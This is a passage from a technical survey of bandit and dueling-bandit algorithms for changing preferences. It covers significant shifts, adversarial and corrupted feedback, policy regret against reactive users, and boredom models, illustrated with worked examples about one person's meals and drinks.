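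These methods can take a long time to become useful in practice. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, 2024) proves that MASTER's test for change never triggers at practical horizons, so MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. MASTER's regret bound has the best possible order, but until the horizon is unreasonably long, the bound is higher than the regret of a system that is wrong in every round. In simulations with abrupt switches, methods that restart when a dedicated statistical test detects a change consistently did better.

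Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, measured how much this monitoring reduces performance on pairwise choices. Their algorithm, METASWIFT, also uses random replays, but it always compares a current candidate with one other active option, so it doesn't have to estimate every pair. They simulated 50,000 rounds with ten options and reshuffled the ranking at each switch.

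| Algorithm | Regret with no switches | Regret with four switches |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filtering, built for fixed preferences | 140 | 14,142 |
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

When a user's preferences never change, METASWIFT's regret is more than twenty times that of the algorithm built for fixed preferences. After only four switches, though, the fixed-preference algorithm does little better than chance. Wrongly assuming that a user's tastes are stable would add more regret than guarding against switches that never happen.

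### Which changes should count

S counts every change in the matrix, however irrelevant. Kleine Buening and Saha give an example with three options, say coffee, tea and juice. Every day, the person has a 55% chance of choosing coffee over either of the others. Between tea and juice, they always choose tea on odd days and juice on even days. The matrix changes every day, so S and the total variation are both about T. Neither formula then gives a useful guarantee, even though a system that always offers coffee has no regret.

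They therefore count only the times the favourite option, the Condorcet winner, changes. The coffee drinker's count is zero, and ANACONDA's guarantee holds with this count in place of S.

Changes of favourite can still overstate the difficulty. If two options are almost equally good, the lead may pass back and forth every week without the person minding much which one they get. Even a large reversal does little harm if it is over in a few days. Suk and Kpotufe deal with both cases by asking when a system really needs to start learning again. They call an option safe until its losses over some stretch of rounds, from s₁ to s₂, satisfy

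Σ (shortfall against the best option of each round) ≥ √(K · (s₂ − s₁))

The right-hand side is roughly what a system would lose over that stretch if it learned from scratch, so staying with a safe option is no worse than starting again. A significant shift occurs once every option has crossed this threshold since the previous shift.

With two options, an option that trails by a margin of 0.3 stops being safe after about 22 rounds, while one that trails by 0.01 stays safe for about 20,000. An option that is always a close second can also stay safe. The different ways of counting switches give very different results for someone who makes one choice a day for ten years.

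| Person | Changes in the matrix | Total variation | Changes of favourite | Significant shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly prefers coffee; tea and juice trade places daily | 3,649 | 3,649 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time, except for a two-week spell each year when the odds reverse | 20 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Drifts slowly away from meat for nine years, then gives it up overnight | over 3,000 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

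This count no longer depends on whether the tea drinker has a stable taste with ten disturbances or a taste that changed twenty times. Tea remains safe because each spell is too short to cross the threshold and the spells are too far apart to add up. For the person who gives up meat, the nine years of drift do not count, since meat remains the favourite throughout. The one significant shift comes about ten days after the visit to the slaughterhouse, when the accumulated loss from offering the meat dish crosses the threshold.

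### One count that covers both kinds of change

For ratings, Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm META has regret of order √(LKT), up to logarithms, where L is the number of significant shifts. It doesn't need L or S as input, and it uses the replay schedule that was later adapted for ANACONDA. L is at most the number of times the favourite changes, which is at most S, so this guarantee implies the one for abrupt switches.

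It also includes the guarantee for a variation budget V. Consider a phase of n rounds that ends in a significant shift, and take the option that is best at the end. Like all the others, it stopped being safe at some point in the phase, so it must once have trailed the best option by at least about √(K/n). It has closed that gap since, which uses up about √(K/n) of the budget. If there are L phases of equal length T/L, they use at least about L · √(KL/T) in total. This cannot exceed V, so

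L is at most about V^(2/3) (T/K)^(1/3)

Substituting this value for L in √(LKT) gives (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), the formula for gradual change. Suk later derived the rates for smooth change in the same way. A designer who counts significant shifts therefore does not have to decide beforehand whether a person's tastes drift or jump.

For the person who gives up meat, the sum of √(Kn) over the two phases is about 110, the same as without the drift. But the proven bound is this sum multiplied by an unspecified constant and, in its simplest form, by the cube of log T, which is more than 500 for ten years of daily choices. A refined version for ratings reduces the logarithmic factor to about 18, which still gives about 2,000 before the constant. The theory explains which changes are hard to follow, but it guarantees almost nothing over ten years of one person's dinners.

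Suk shows that when a safe option exists throughout, a system can avoid the √T regret that comes from checking for change. A simple algorithm that drops bad options and never retries them then has regret of at most order log T divided by the gap, summed over the inferior options and the stable periods. This is consistent with Garivier and Moulines, because in their hard case a rejected option becomes much better than the rest for a long time, which leaves no option safe. But relying on this algorithm requires knowing in advance that no significant shift will come, because it never retries dropped options and so would miss one.

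### When pairwise choices hide the safe option

META learns from ratings. Suk and Agarwal asked whether a system that sees only pairwise choices could match its guarantee, and proved that in general it cannot. It can if preferences always satisfy two conditions. In each round there must be a ranking of the options such that, whenever x ranks above y and y above z, the margins g(x, y) = P(x, y) − 1/2 satisfy

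- strong stochastic transitivity: g(x, z) is at least as large as both g(x, y) and g(y, z);
- the stochastic triangle inequality: g(x, z) is no larger than g(x, y) + g(y, z).

For example, suppose someone chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 70% of the time. The transitivity condition then requires them to choose x over z at least 70% of the time, and the triangle inequality limits this to at most 80%. When both conditions hold, METASWIFT has regret of order √(LKT), up to logarithmic factors.

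To see what goes wrong without them, suppose someone chooses between a sweet, a medium and a sour lemonade. Each day, a fair coin flip determines whether they want something sweeter or more sour. They can hardly tell neighbouring lemonades apart, but they always notice the difference between sweet and sour. Let ε be a number smaller than 1/√T.

| Probability of choosing | On a sweet day | On a sour day | On average |
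|---|---|---|---|
| sweet over medium | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 |
| medium over sour | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 |
| sweet over sour | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The medium lemonade is never more than ε behind the best one. Over n rounds it loses at most εn, which is less than √n, so it stays safe for the whole horizon and no significant shift occurs. A system that always offered it would have regret below √T. The sweet lemonade loses 1/2 on every sour day and the sour lemonade loses 1/2 on every sweet day, so each loses 1/4 per day on average.

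Because the system has no information about what kind of day it is, the person's answer is a fair coin toss whichever pair it offers, as the last column shows. Each offer of the sweet or sour lemonade adds 1/4 to the regret on average, so if the system's regret with this person is below T/8, more than half of its offers must be of the medium lemonade. Now give the same system a second person, for whom the medium and sour lemonades have exchanged roles, so that the sour one is always nearly as good as the best. This person's answers are also fair coin tosses, so the system cannot tell the two people apart and again offers the medium lemonade more than half the time. For the second person, each of those offers adds 1/4 to the regret on average, so the regret is above T/8. Every system therefore has regret of at least T/8 with one of the two people, although neither ever undergoes a significant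 shift.

The table satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but violates the triangle inequality, because the margin between sweet and sour is 1/2 while the two smaller margins add up to only 2ε. This can't happen with ratings, because medium can't score nearly the same as both sweet and sour on a day when those two are far apart. If medium is close to the best on both kinds of day, it must score well above sour on sweet days and well above sweet on sour days. Its average rating is then clearly the highest, so a system that receives ratings can find it.

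Suk and Agarwal give another example, which violates transitivity instead. It could describe a traveller who chooses between a train and two identical flights whose prices overtake each other at random. The traveller always prefers the cheaper flight to the more expensive one, but prefers either flight to the train by only ε, so the train is always a safe choice. Yet the recorded choices between every pair again look like fair coin tosses.

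As with the coin-flip person, these records look just like those of somebody who is permanently indifferent. The difference is that a simple policy would serve the lemonade drinker almost perfectly. The system can't find that policy from choices alone, but other information could make it possible. A system given the sugar content of each lemonade might predict that the middle one was a good compromise, and a system given the prices could learn that the traveller wants the cheaper flight.

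### Do people's choices satisfy the two conditions?

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions, so a designer who uses it already assumes them. Kleine Buening and Saha say that the same holds for any model in which the probability of choosing an option is a symmetric, increasing function of the difference between two hidden scores. This is true of transitivity but not always of the triangle inequality, which holds if each further increase in the difference adds less to the margin than the one before, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The triangle inequality can fail for someone who doesn't notice small differences but reliably notices larger ones, like the lemonade drinker.

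Ordinary choices probably break both conditions often. The triangle inequality may fail when options differ by close to the limit of what people can perceive, as with small differences in saltiness or screen brightness. Transitivity may fail when two of the options are easy to compare and the third is of a different kind. Someone may always choose a Paris hotel room with free breakfast over the same room without it, yet be torn between either one and a room in Rome. The transitivity condition would require them to choose Paris with breakfast over Rome as reliably as they choose it over Paris without breakfast. People whose preferences form a cycle also violate the conditions, since no ranking fits their preferences.

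People whose choices break the conditions are not necessarily hard to serve. In both of Suk and Agarwal's examples, the favourite also changes in about half of all rounds, and the proof depends on those frequent changes. ANACONDA's guarantee in terms of changes of favourite requires neither condition, only that in every round one option beats each of the others. If the lemonade drinker changed favourite ten times in a million rounds, the guarantee would bound regret at about 10,000, up to constants and logarithmic factors, even if their choices did not resemble the Bradley–Terry model.

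## Adversarial change: assuming nothing about how preferences move

A variation budget and a limit on switches both exclude people whose preferences change more than they allow, and a designer who sets either limit too low loses the guarantee. The adversarial model sets no limit, so preferences may drift, jump, cycle or flip at random. In exchange, the guarantee compares the system's performance only with that of the best fixed option.

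### The oblivious adversary

An oblivious adversary chooses the whole sequence of preference matrices before the first round and cannot revise it in response to what the system offers. (An adaptive adversary can, which makes regret harder to interpret.) The system has no prior information about the sequence.

An adversarial model allows every possible sequence of preferences and does not assume that anyone is hostile. Its guarantees hold for whichever sequence a particular person produces, so the designer needs no theory of how tastes change. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, adopted the model because in some problems, such as choosing routes through a communication network, it may be impossible to determine the right statistical assumptions. The same is arguably true of one person's tastes over ten years.

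A system has to randomise its offers to get such a guarantee. Suppose it chooses between two options by a deterministic rule. The adversary can run the rule beforehand and write a sequence in which the option on offer is always worth 0 and the other is worth 1. Over T rounds the two options are worth T in total, so always offering the better one would earn at least T/2, while the system earns nothing. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* points out that an adversary who can simulate the system like this gains nothing from being able to react to it.

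### Exp3 step by step

Exp3, the algorithm that Besbes and colleagues restart at intervals, comes from Auer and colleagues' paper. It works with ratings between 0 and 1.

1. Give each of the K options a weight of 1.
2. In each round, offer option x with probability p(x) = (1 − γ) · w(x)/W + γ/K, where w(x) is its weight, W is the sum of all the weights and γ is a small number.
3. Divide the rating of the offered option by the probability of having offered it. The result is the option's estimated rating for this round. Every other option gets an estimate of zero.
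4. Multiply the weight of the offered option by e raised to the power γ/K times its estimate.

Dividing by the probability in step 3 removes the need for assumptions about how preferences move. If the system offers an option one time in ten and the person would rate it 0.6, the estimate is 6 with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise. This averages 0.6, so the estimate is right on average for that round. Exp3 only adds up these estimates of what each option has been worth so far, so it doesn't have to treat last week's ratings as samples of today's preferences, as a sliding window does.

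Auer and colleagues prove that the expected static regret is at most

(e − 1)γT + (K ln K)/γ

Raising γ makes the offers more random and the weights noisier, while lowering it makes the weights take longer to favour the best option. The best compromise gives a bound of 2.63 √(KT ln K). For two dishes and ten years of daily dinners, γ is about 1.5% and the bound is about 190, or 0.05 per dinner. This is an advantage over many of the guarantees for a moving benchmark, which are almost meaningless over so short a horizon.

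### Two copies that compete

A choice between tea and coffee gives neither of them a rating. Saha and Gupta's algorithm DEX3.P gets around this in the same way as their algorithm for switches, by running two copies of Exp3 against each other. The copy whose option the person chooses records a rating of 1, and the other records 0. If the copies pick a and b, their expected shortfalls against a fixed option m are

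- first copy: P(m, b) − P(a, b)
- second copy: P(m, a) − P(b, a)

Since P(a, b) and P(b, a) add up to 1, the average of the two shortfalls is ½ [g(m, a) + g(m, b)], which is the loss summed in static regret. The system therefore has low regret if both copies do.

Even when a person's preferences are fixed, the ratings each copy records still change, because tea wins more often when the other copy has picked something bad. Standard algorithms for fixed payoffs lose their guarantees here, but Exp3 needs no assumption about where the ratings come from. Saha and Gupta prove that DEX3.P has static regret of order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, for any sequence of preference matrices. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, lower this to 4√(KT) + 1 in expectation with a different weighting rule. They also show that one copy is enough if it draws both options independently.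 With two options, their bound drops below the worst possible regret, T/2, after about 130 rounds. After 3,650 rounds, the bound is 343 and the worst possible regret is 1,825.

### What the designer gives up

For people who never change, √(KT) is also the best possible worst-case guarantee. Auer and colleagues prove that for every algorithm and every horizon, some set of options with fixed payoff distributions produces regret of that order. Dropping every assumption about change therefore weakens the worst-case guarantee by no more than constant and logarithmic factors.

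A system that assumes nothing about how preferences move need not do much worse when they are stable. Saha and Gaillard's algorithm, which tolerates adversarial change, also has regret of order log T when preferences are fixed and one option clearly beats the rest. With ten options, a million rounds and a favourite that beats each of the others 70% of the time, its regret bound falls from about 12,650 to 3,100, and the designer doesn't have to specify beforehand whether preferences will be fixed or adversarial. This is compatible with Garivier and Moulines's proof that a system with logarithmic regret for a stable person does badly when a rejected option has one good spell, because their result compares the system with the best option at each moment. Saha and Gaillard's bound compares it with the single best option overall, so a good spell changes the benchmark only if it is long enough to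 change which option that is.

So the guarantee is cheap because the benchmark is weak, and another theorem of Auer and colleagues makes it possible to say how weak. They let the system compete with any list of N strategies, each of which recommends what to offer in every round, and obtain regret of order √(KT ln N). For two dishes and 3,650 dinners, leaving out the constant, this gives:

| Strategies the system competes with | N | √(KT ln N) |
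|---|---|---|
| Always meat, or always vegetarian | 2 | 71 |
| Every plan with at most one switch | 7,300 | 255 |
| Every plan with at most ten switches | about 2 × 10²⁹ | 702 |
| Every plan | 2³⁶⁵⁰ | 4,298 |

Regret cannot exceed 3,650, so the bound in the last row guarantees nothing. Every row allows the person's preferences to change in any way. The switches are counted in the plan the system is compared with, so the guarantee for ten switches holds even for someone whose preferences flip daily, though the best plan with ten switches may serve them poorly.

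Until recently, a designer had to choose a number of switches in advance to get the best rate for it. *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) gives one algorithm for ratings that has regret of order √((S + 1)KT), up to logarithms, for every number of switches S at once. It starts with a cautious version of Exp3 and runs small tests over stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds to check whether shifting towards some fixed option would have done better. When the accumulated improvement passes a threshold, the algorithm doubles its learning rate and restarts. It never estimates S or tries to detect when a switch happens. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can achieve this against an adaptive adversary. Running two copies against each other therefore doesn't extend the result to pairwise choices, because each copy reacts to the other.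 The result settles the question in theory, but the logarithmic factor is the fourth power of log T, about 4,500 for ten years of dinners, so the guarantee is not yet useful in practice.

### Someone whose values reverse

Suppose a person always wants meat for five years and always wants the vegetarian dish for the next five. As in the two-phase example with options A and B, a system can serve meat throughout and have no static regret. Exp3 would come close to doing so. By the time of the change, meat leads by about 1,825 points in Exp3's estimated totals. The vegetarian dish then gains about one point a day on average, so it needs roughly five more years to catch up. For most of that time, Exp3 mainly serves meat to a person who wants the vegetarian dish, while still meeting its static regret guarantee.

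With three options, the best fixed choice may not suit the person either before or after their preferences change. Suppose someone can spend each Saturday working overtime, being with their family, or splitting the day between the two.

| Probability of choosing | First five years | Next five years | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| overtime over the mixed day | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| family over the mixed day | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
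| overtime over family | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The mixed day beats both alternatives on average, so a system that proposes it on all 520 Saturdays has a static regret of zero. But the person's favourite at the time always beats it by 0.2, so the system's dynamic regret is 104. Static regret in effect compares the system with the option that does best when the preferences of every moment count equally. Few people would accept that their views of five years ago should count as much as their present ones in deciding what they get today.

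The best reply is that many apparent changes are not changes of this kind. If someone's answers fluctuate unpredictably around a stable baseline, the fixed benchmark picks out the baseline, while a moving benchmark penalizes the system for missing fluctuations nobody could have predicted. Finding out how many people fit this description takes panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly. The reply also holds only if the fluctuations are unpredictable. Someone who wants tea on weekdays and coffee at weekends has a stable taste that no single drink satisfies. The theorem about lists of strategies helps here, because a designer who thinks of this rule in advance can include it among the strategies the system is compared with. Even a thousand such rules raise the bound only to about 2.6 times √(KT), ignoring the constant factor.

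### Measuring by Borda score

The √(KT) guarantee also depends on what "best" means. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, use the Borda score, which is an option's average chance of beating the others:

bₜ(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ Pₜ(x, y), summed over all y other than x

Some option always has the highest score, even when preferences form a cycle. The benchmark is the option with the highest total score over all rounds, and the loss in each round is the benchmark's score minus the average score of the two options offered. Saha and colleagues prove that the best possible regret against an oblivious adversary grows as K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithms. With eight options (K) and a million rounds (T), that is 20,000, compared with about 2,800 for √(KT).

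The added difficulty arises even when preferences stay fixed, as they do in the example behind the lower bound. Half the options are good and half are bad. Each good option beats each bad one 90% of the time, except for one good option that wins slightly more often, at 90% + ε. Comparing good options with each other doesn't help identify the best one, because the person is indifferent between them. The system has to compare good options with bad ones instead, losing about 0.2 each time, and it needs about K/ε² such comparisons to find the winner. If it gives up the search, it loses about ε per round. When ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), the total loss is on the order of K^(1/3) T^(2/3) either way. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) also finds that regret has to grow like T^(2/3) with fixed preferences, in a model that describes pairs of options by their features.

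The Borda score can also rank an option highest when the person likes another one more. Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea 55% of the time and coffee over juice 55% of the time, but tea over juice 90% of the time. Coffee beats both alternatives but scores 0.55, while tea scores 0.675 because it beats juice so often. A system that minimises Borda regret would serve tea to this person, who prefers coffee. This seems a good reason to prefer the original benchmark when the choices come from a single person rather than a vote or a tournament.

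Saha and colleagues also analyse a formal version of the stable baseline. Preferences may change in any way from day to day, provided that one option's average Borda score to date always exceeds every other option's by at least Δ. Their algorithm offers random pairs until one option is clearly ahead, then offers only that option from then on. Regret grows only like (K/Δ²) log T, but if the assumption later fails, the algorithm cannot detect this because it no longer compares options.

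### Corrupted answers and changed minds

In all these models, each recorded choice reflects what the person wanted at the time. Records can also be wrong, because a competitor posts fake reviews, say, or someone else uses the account. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, model this with ratings drawn from fixed distributions, some of which an adversary then alters. The total corruption is

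C = Σₜ (the largest alteration to any option's rating in round t)

and a corruption budget is a cap on C. Algorithms that permanently drop bad options are easy to fool here. A few false answers at the start can make them drop the best option, and they never try it again. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, keep trying every option occasionally, and their regret rises only in proportion to C. For pairwise choices, Saha and Gaillard's algorithm adds at most 2C to its bound for fixed preferences.

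A corruption budget suits brief departures from a baseline but is useless for lasting ones. The tea drinker whose odds reverse for two weeks each year has a variation of 12 over ten years, and a C of about 84 if those spells are treated as corruption. The person who turns vegetarian after five years has a variation of 1, because the table changes once, but a C of 1,825, because every later choice departs from the original preference.

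The two readings also imply different standards of good service. Gupta and colleagues measure regret by the original, unaltered averages. If the vegetarian's new choices are corrupted data, the system should keep serving meat, but if they reflect a change of mind, it should follow them. The record is the same in both cases. Lykouris and colleagues give construction work next to a restaurant as an example of non-malicious corruption, though it could also count as a real change in preference. The restaurant is less pleasant while the work lasts, and a diner who avoids it is reporting accurately.

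Resistance to corruption can delay or hide a real change. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last, and uses only the previous epoch's data to set how often it offers each option. It would eventually follow a lasting change, but a person who changes their mind early in an epoch may have to wait about three times as long as they have already used the system before it responds. *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection* (2021) shows a related limit on tests for change. When attackers can contaminate data to create false changes or disguise real ones, the smallest detectable change depends on the share of data they contaminate. If 10% of answers may be false, for instance, false answers alone could explain a fall from choosing meat 60% of the time to 55%, so no test can establish that the person has changed.

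More recent methods reduce the influence of suspect comparisons. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) weights comparisons differently to limit the effect of manipulated ones, and in simulations its regret stayed below that of rival methods as the corruption budget rose from 10 to 20. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, protect a common way of training language models on people's comparisons of their answers. They remove a set number of comparisons whose reversal would affect training most, without trying to identify which ones an attacker reversed. In their setting, the removed comparisons are those whose two answers differ most in their features. They acknowledge that the removal can bias training even when every label is genuine. If a person's values have changed, the change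 probably shows most clearly in comparisons between very different answers, which this defence discards first.

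## Change that the system itself causes

Variation budgets, limits on switches and the oblivious adversary all assume that a person's preferences would have changed in the same way whatever the system did. Static and dynamic regret both depend on this assumption. To calculate how well a rival that always served the vegetarian dish would have done, both measures keep the recorded preferences and change only the dishes. But if five years of meat dinners helped form a person's taste for meat, five years of vegetarian dinners might have formed a different taste, in which case the recorded preferences are the wrong ones to use.

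### Regret against an opponent that reacts

An adaptive adversary is an opponent whose next move may depend on the system's past actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the loss in round t as fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), a function of every offer so far. For an oblivious adversary, only the latest offer xₜ matters. They then compare two scores:

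Ordinary regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − the smallest value, over fixed options y, of Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

Policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − the smallest value, over fixed options y, of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret evaluates the rival's offer of y under the history that the system created, while policy regret evaluates it under the history that the rival's own offers would have created.

Suppose an app picks one episode for a viewer every evening. Episodes that end on a cliffhanger keep the viewer awake, which leaves the viewer too tired to enjoy much the next evening.

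| Tonight's episode | Rating if last night's was self-contained | Rating if last night's was a cliffhanger |
|---|---|---|
| Cliffhanger | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Self-contained | 0.8 | 0.2 |

On any given evening the cliffhanger is rated 0.1 higher, so an app that always picks it has no ordinary regret, static or dynamic. Over a year, its ratings add up to about 110. Always picking self-contained episodes would have given a total of 292, so the app's policy regret is about 182. Arora and colleagues say that an algorithm can get low ordinary regret by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

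No system can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Let y be the option that the system is most likely to offer first. The opponent sets no loss in the first round. In every later round, it sets a loss of 1 if the first offer was y, and no loss otherwise. With two options, the system starts with y at least half the time, so its average total loss over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/2, while always making the other offer would give no loss. The system's ordinary regret is zero, because in each round every offer has the same loss. A person who gets food poisoning at the first restaurant an assistant suggests, and never trusts the assistant again, is a little like this opponent.

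The proof fails if the person forgets. Suppose their reactions depend only on the current offer and the m before it. Arora and colleagues then divide the horizon into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. A standard algorithm picks one option for each batch, the system offers it throughout, and the algorithm learns only the average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the person reacts as if the system had always offered that option, so the average is close to the option's long-run cost. Longer batches make it closer but leave fewer batches to learn from. With Exp3 and τ of order T^(1/3), policy regret is at most about

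(m + 1) · (7K log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

For two dishes and ten years of dinners, each batch lasts about a week. If the person's memory also lasts a week, the bound is about 4,000, more than the number of dinners. A designer who knew the memory's length could use six-week batches and lower the bound to about 1,900, still half the worst possible loss. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that later work proved T^(2/3) to be the best possible order, even if the only reaction is a penalty for switching between options.

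Low policy regret doesn't guarantee low ordinary regret. In an example from the same paper with two possible offers, an offer earns 1/2 if it matches both of the last two offers and 1 if it differs from both. If the last two offers differed from each other, any offer earns 0. A system that never changes its offer earns 1/2 per round, as much as any fixed option could, so its policy regret is zero. But the other option would have earned 1 in every round, so its ordinary regret over T rounds is T/2. A system that switches offers every two rounds alternates between earning 1 and 0 and has no lasting regret of either kind, so the paper goes too far in concluding that no sequence of offers can do well by both measures here.

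### Fifty comics in two orders

Few experiments have tested the premise on people. Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, asked crowdworkers to read 50 comics in one sitting and rate each from 1 to 9. The analysis covers the 316 people, of the 360 who finished, who passed the attention checks. Most chose their own comics or received recommendations from bandit algorithms. The test of fixed preferences used the other 78, who all read the same ten comics from each of five series. Forty of them saw the series in rotation, while the other 38 finished one series before starting the next. If a person's taste for each series were fixed, the order should not affect the series' average rating.

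The table gives the average rating in rotation minus the average rating in blocks. Frequent readers are those who read comics daily.

| Series | Everyone (78) | Frequent readers (33) | Infrequent readers (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.290 | −0.394 | 0.784 |
| Gag | 0.132 | −0.556 | 0.635 |
| Political, conservative | 0.445 | −0.694 | 1.274 |
| Office | 0.047 | −0.647 | 0.552 |
| Political, liberal | 0.573 | −0.664 | 1.475 |

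The liberal political series had the largest overall difference, at 0.573 points (95% interval 0.301 to 0.837). The differences for the family and conservative series were also statistically significant, but those for the gag and office series were not. Infrequent readers rated every series higher in rotation than in blocks, and frequent readers did the reverse.

Tiredness alone should not move all five series in the same direction. In the block order each series had its own place in the sitting, so the last one may have suffered because readers were tired by then, regardless of what they were reading. But both orders fill the same 50 places, so tiredness should raise some series and lower others by amounts that roughly cancel out.

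Differences between the groups could do that, because a group with more generous raters scores everything higher. Judging by the spread of total scores that Leqi and colleagues report, people's average ratings varied with a standard deviation of about 1 point. That would typically produce a chance gap of about 0.3 between the two groups of infrequent readers and nearly 0.4 between the two groups of frequent readers. Averaged over the five series, the actual gaps were 0.94 for infrequent readers and −0.59 for frequent readers. The gap among infrequent readers also widened during the session, as growing boredom would predict, while the gap among frequent readers stayed roughly constant, as a difference in generosity would predict. The evidence that infrequent readers want variety is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that frequent readers want repetition is much weaker. The published intervals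 are also probably too narrow, because they come from resampling single ratings instead of whole people.

Participants read 50 comics in a row in less than 30 minutes, which few people normally do, so the study may have caused boredom that ordinary use would not. It had no follow-up, so it can't show whether any change lasted to the next day. The researchers also chose comics partly because most people have no strong opinions about them, and expected recommendations to have less effect on something like music. Still, the order of the offers seems to have changed infrequent readers' ratings of the same comics within half an hour. Boredom is a more plausible explanation than a fixed sequence of preferences, though such a sequence could produce the same pattern if these readers' taste for each of the five series happened to dip during that series' block.

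### Boredom and recovery

Boredom follows a pattern that a system can learn, whereas an adaptive adversary may react in any way. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) assumes that an option's expected rating falls with the number of times the system has offered it. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) compares this with decline that happens anyway, as when news goes out of date. Researchers call an option "rested" if it changes only when the system offers it, and "restless" if it changes regardless.

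Their algorithm handles either kind of change without needing to know which is occurring. For each option, it averages the last rating, the last two, the last three and so on, adds a margin for noise to each average, and keeps the lowest result as the option's score. It then offers the option with the highest score. Since ratings never rise, any past average plus its margin is a safe upper limit on the next rating. A rejected option also cannot have improved in the meantime, so the system doesn't need to keep retrying it. This lets the algorithm achieve logarithmic regret in stable periods, which Garivier and Moulines showed is impossible when a rejected option can improve.

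But if one option is rested and another is restless, every system can have linear regret. For example, an album is worth 1 per evening but may go stale after T/2 plays, and a series of concert broadcasts is worth 1/2 per evening but ends halfway through the horizon of T evenings. Suppose a system picks n concerts in the first half.

- If the album never goes stale, each concert wastes 1/2, so regret is n/2.
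- If it does go stale, the best plan is to hear all the concerts first and save the album for later, so regret is T/4 − n/2.

The system cannot tell these cases apart until the concerts are over. The two regrets add up to T/4, so at least one is T/8 or more.

People also recover from boredom. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) makes an option's expected rating depend on how long ago the system last offered it, and *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) assumes that a longer gap between offers never lowers that rating. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2021) also accounts for how many times in a row the system has offered the option, so the expected rating can be lower for the tenth consecutive offer than for the second.

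In one example, a person rates one option 1 after a rest but only ε when it comes twice in a row, and always rates the other 0. Over T rounds, a system that picks the better option each time repeats the first one and collects little more than εT, while one that alternates collects T/2. Ordinary regret does not detect this failure, since each repeat is the best choice at that moment. Policy regret against fixed options does not detect it either, because no fixed option does better. The system has to be compared with the best schedule, which is NP-hard to find, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Laforgue and colleagues prove regret of order KT^(3/4) against that schedule with K options, up to logarithms, but their algorithm also has to solve a hard planning problem.

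Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give boredom an explicit equation. An option's satiation level s changes according to

sₜ₊₁ = γ(sₜ + uₜ) + noise

where uₜ is 1 if the system offered the option in round t and 0 otherwise. The person rates the option b − λsₜ. If b is 8, λ is 2 and γ is 1/2, a song on repeat scores 8, then 7, then 6.5, and gradually approaches 6. Each round of rest halves the shortfall. If all the options have the same b, λ and γ, simple rotation is optimal. Otherwise the system has to plan ahead, since it may pay to let a favourite recover for longer.

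To learn how quickly someone gets bored, the algorithm bores them by offering each of the K options many times in a row, which takes about T^(2/3) of the T rounds in total. With two dishes and ten years of dinners, that means serving meat for nearly four months, then the vegetarian dish for just as long. The algorithm's regret is then of order √K · T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, compared with the best plan for each short stretch of rounds. But every comparison starts from the boredom the system has already caused, so causing that boredom does not add to the regret.

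All of these models would be wrong about someone who comes to like an option through exposure, as daily comics readers perhaps do. Seznec and colleagues note that the problem is much harder when ratings rise with use, even without noise. An option with low ratings at first may become the best one, but only after many trials.

### Tastes that move towards the recommendations

Boredom wears off, but exposure may also change what a person likes in the long term. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a system that assumes fixed tastes while changing them. A list of features w describes each item, a list ψ describes the user's preferences, and the expected rating is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each recommendation moves the user part of the way towards the recommended item:

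ψₜ₊₁ = ψₜ + βₜ(w − ψₜ)

The fraction βₜ shrinks over time because early experiences tend to shape tastes most. The system fits a regression to all past ratings as if ψ had never changed. It then recommends each item with probability proportional to e^(a × estimated rating), so raising a shifts the system from exploration toward exploitation.

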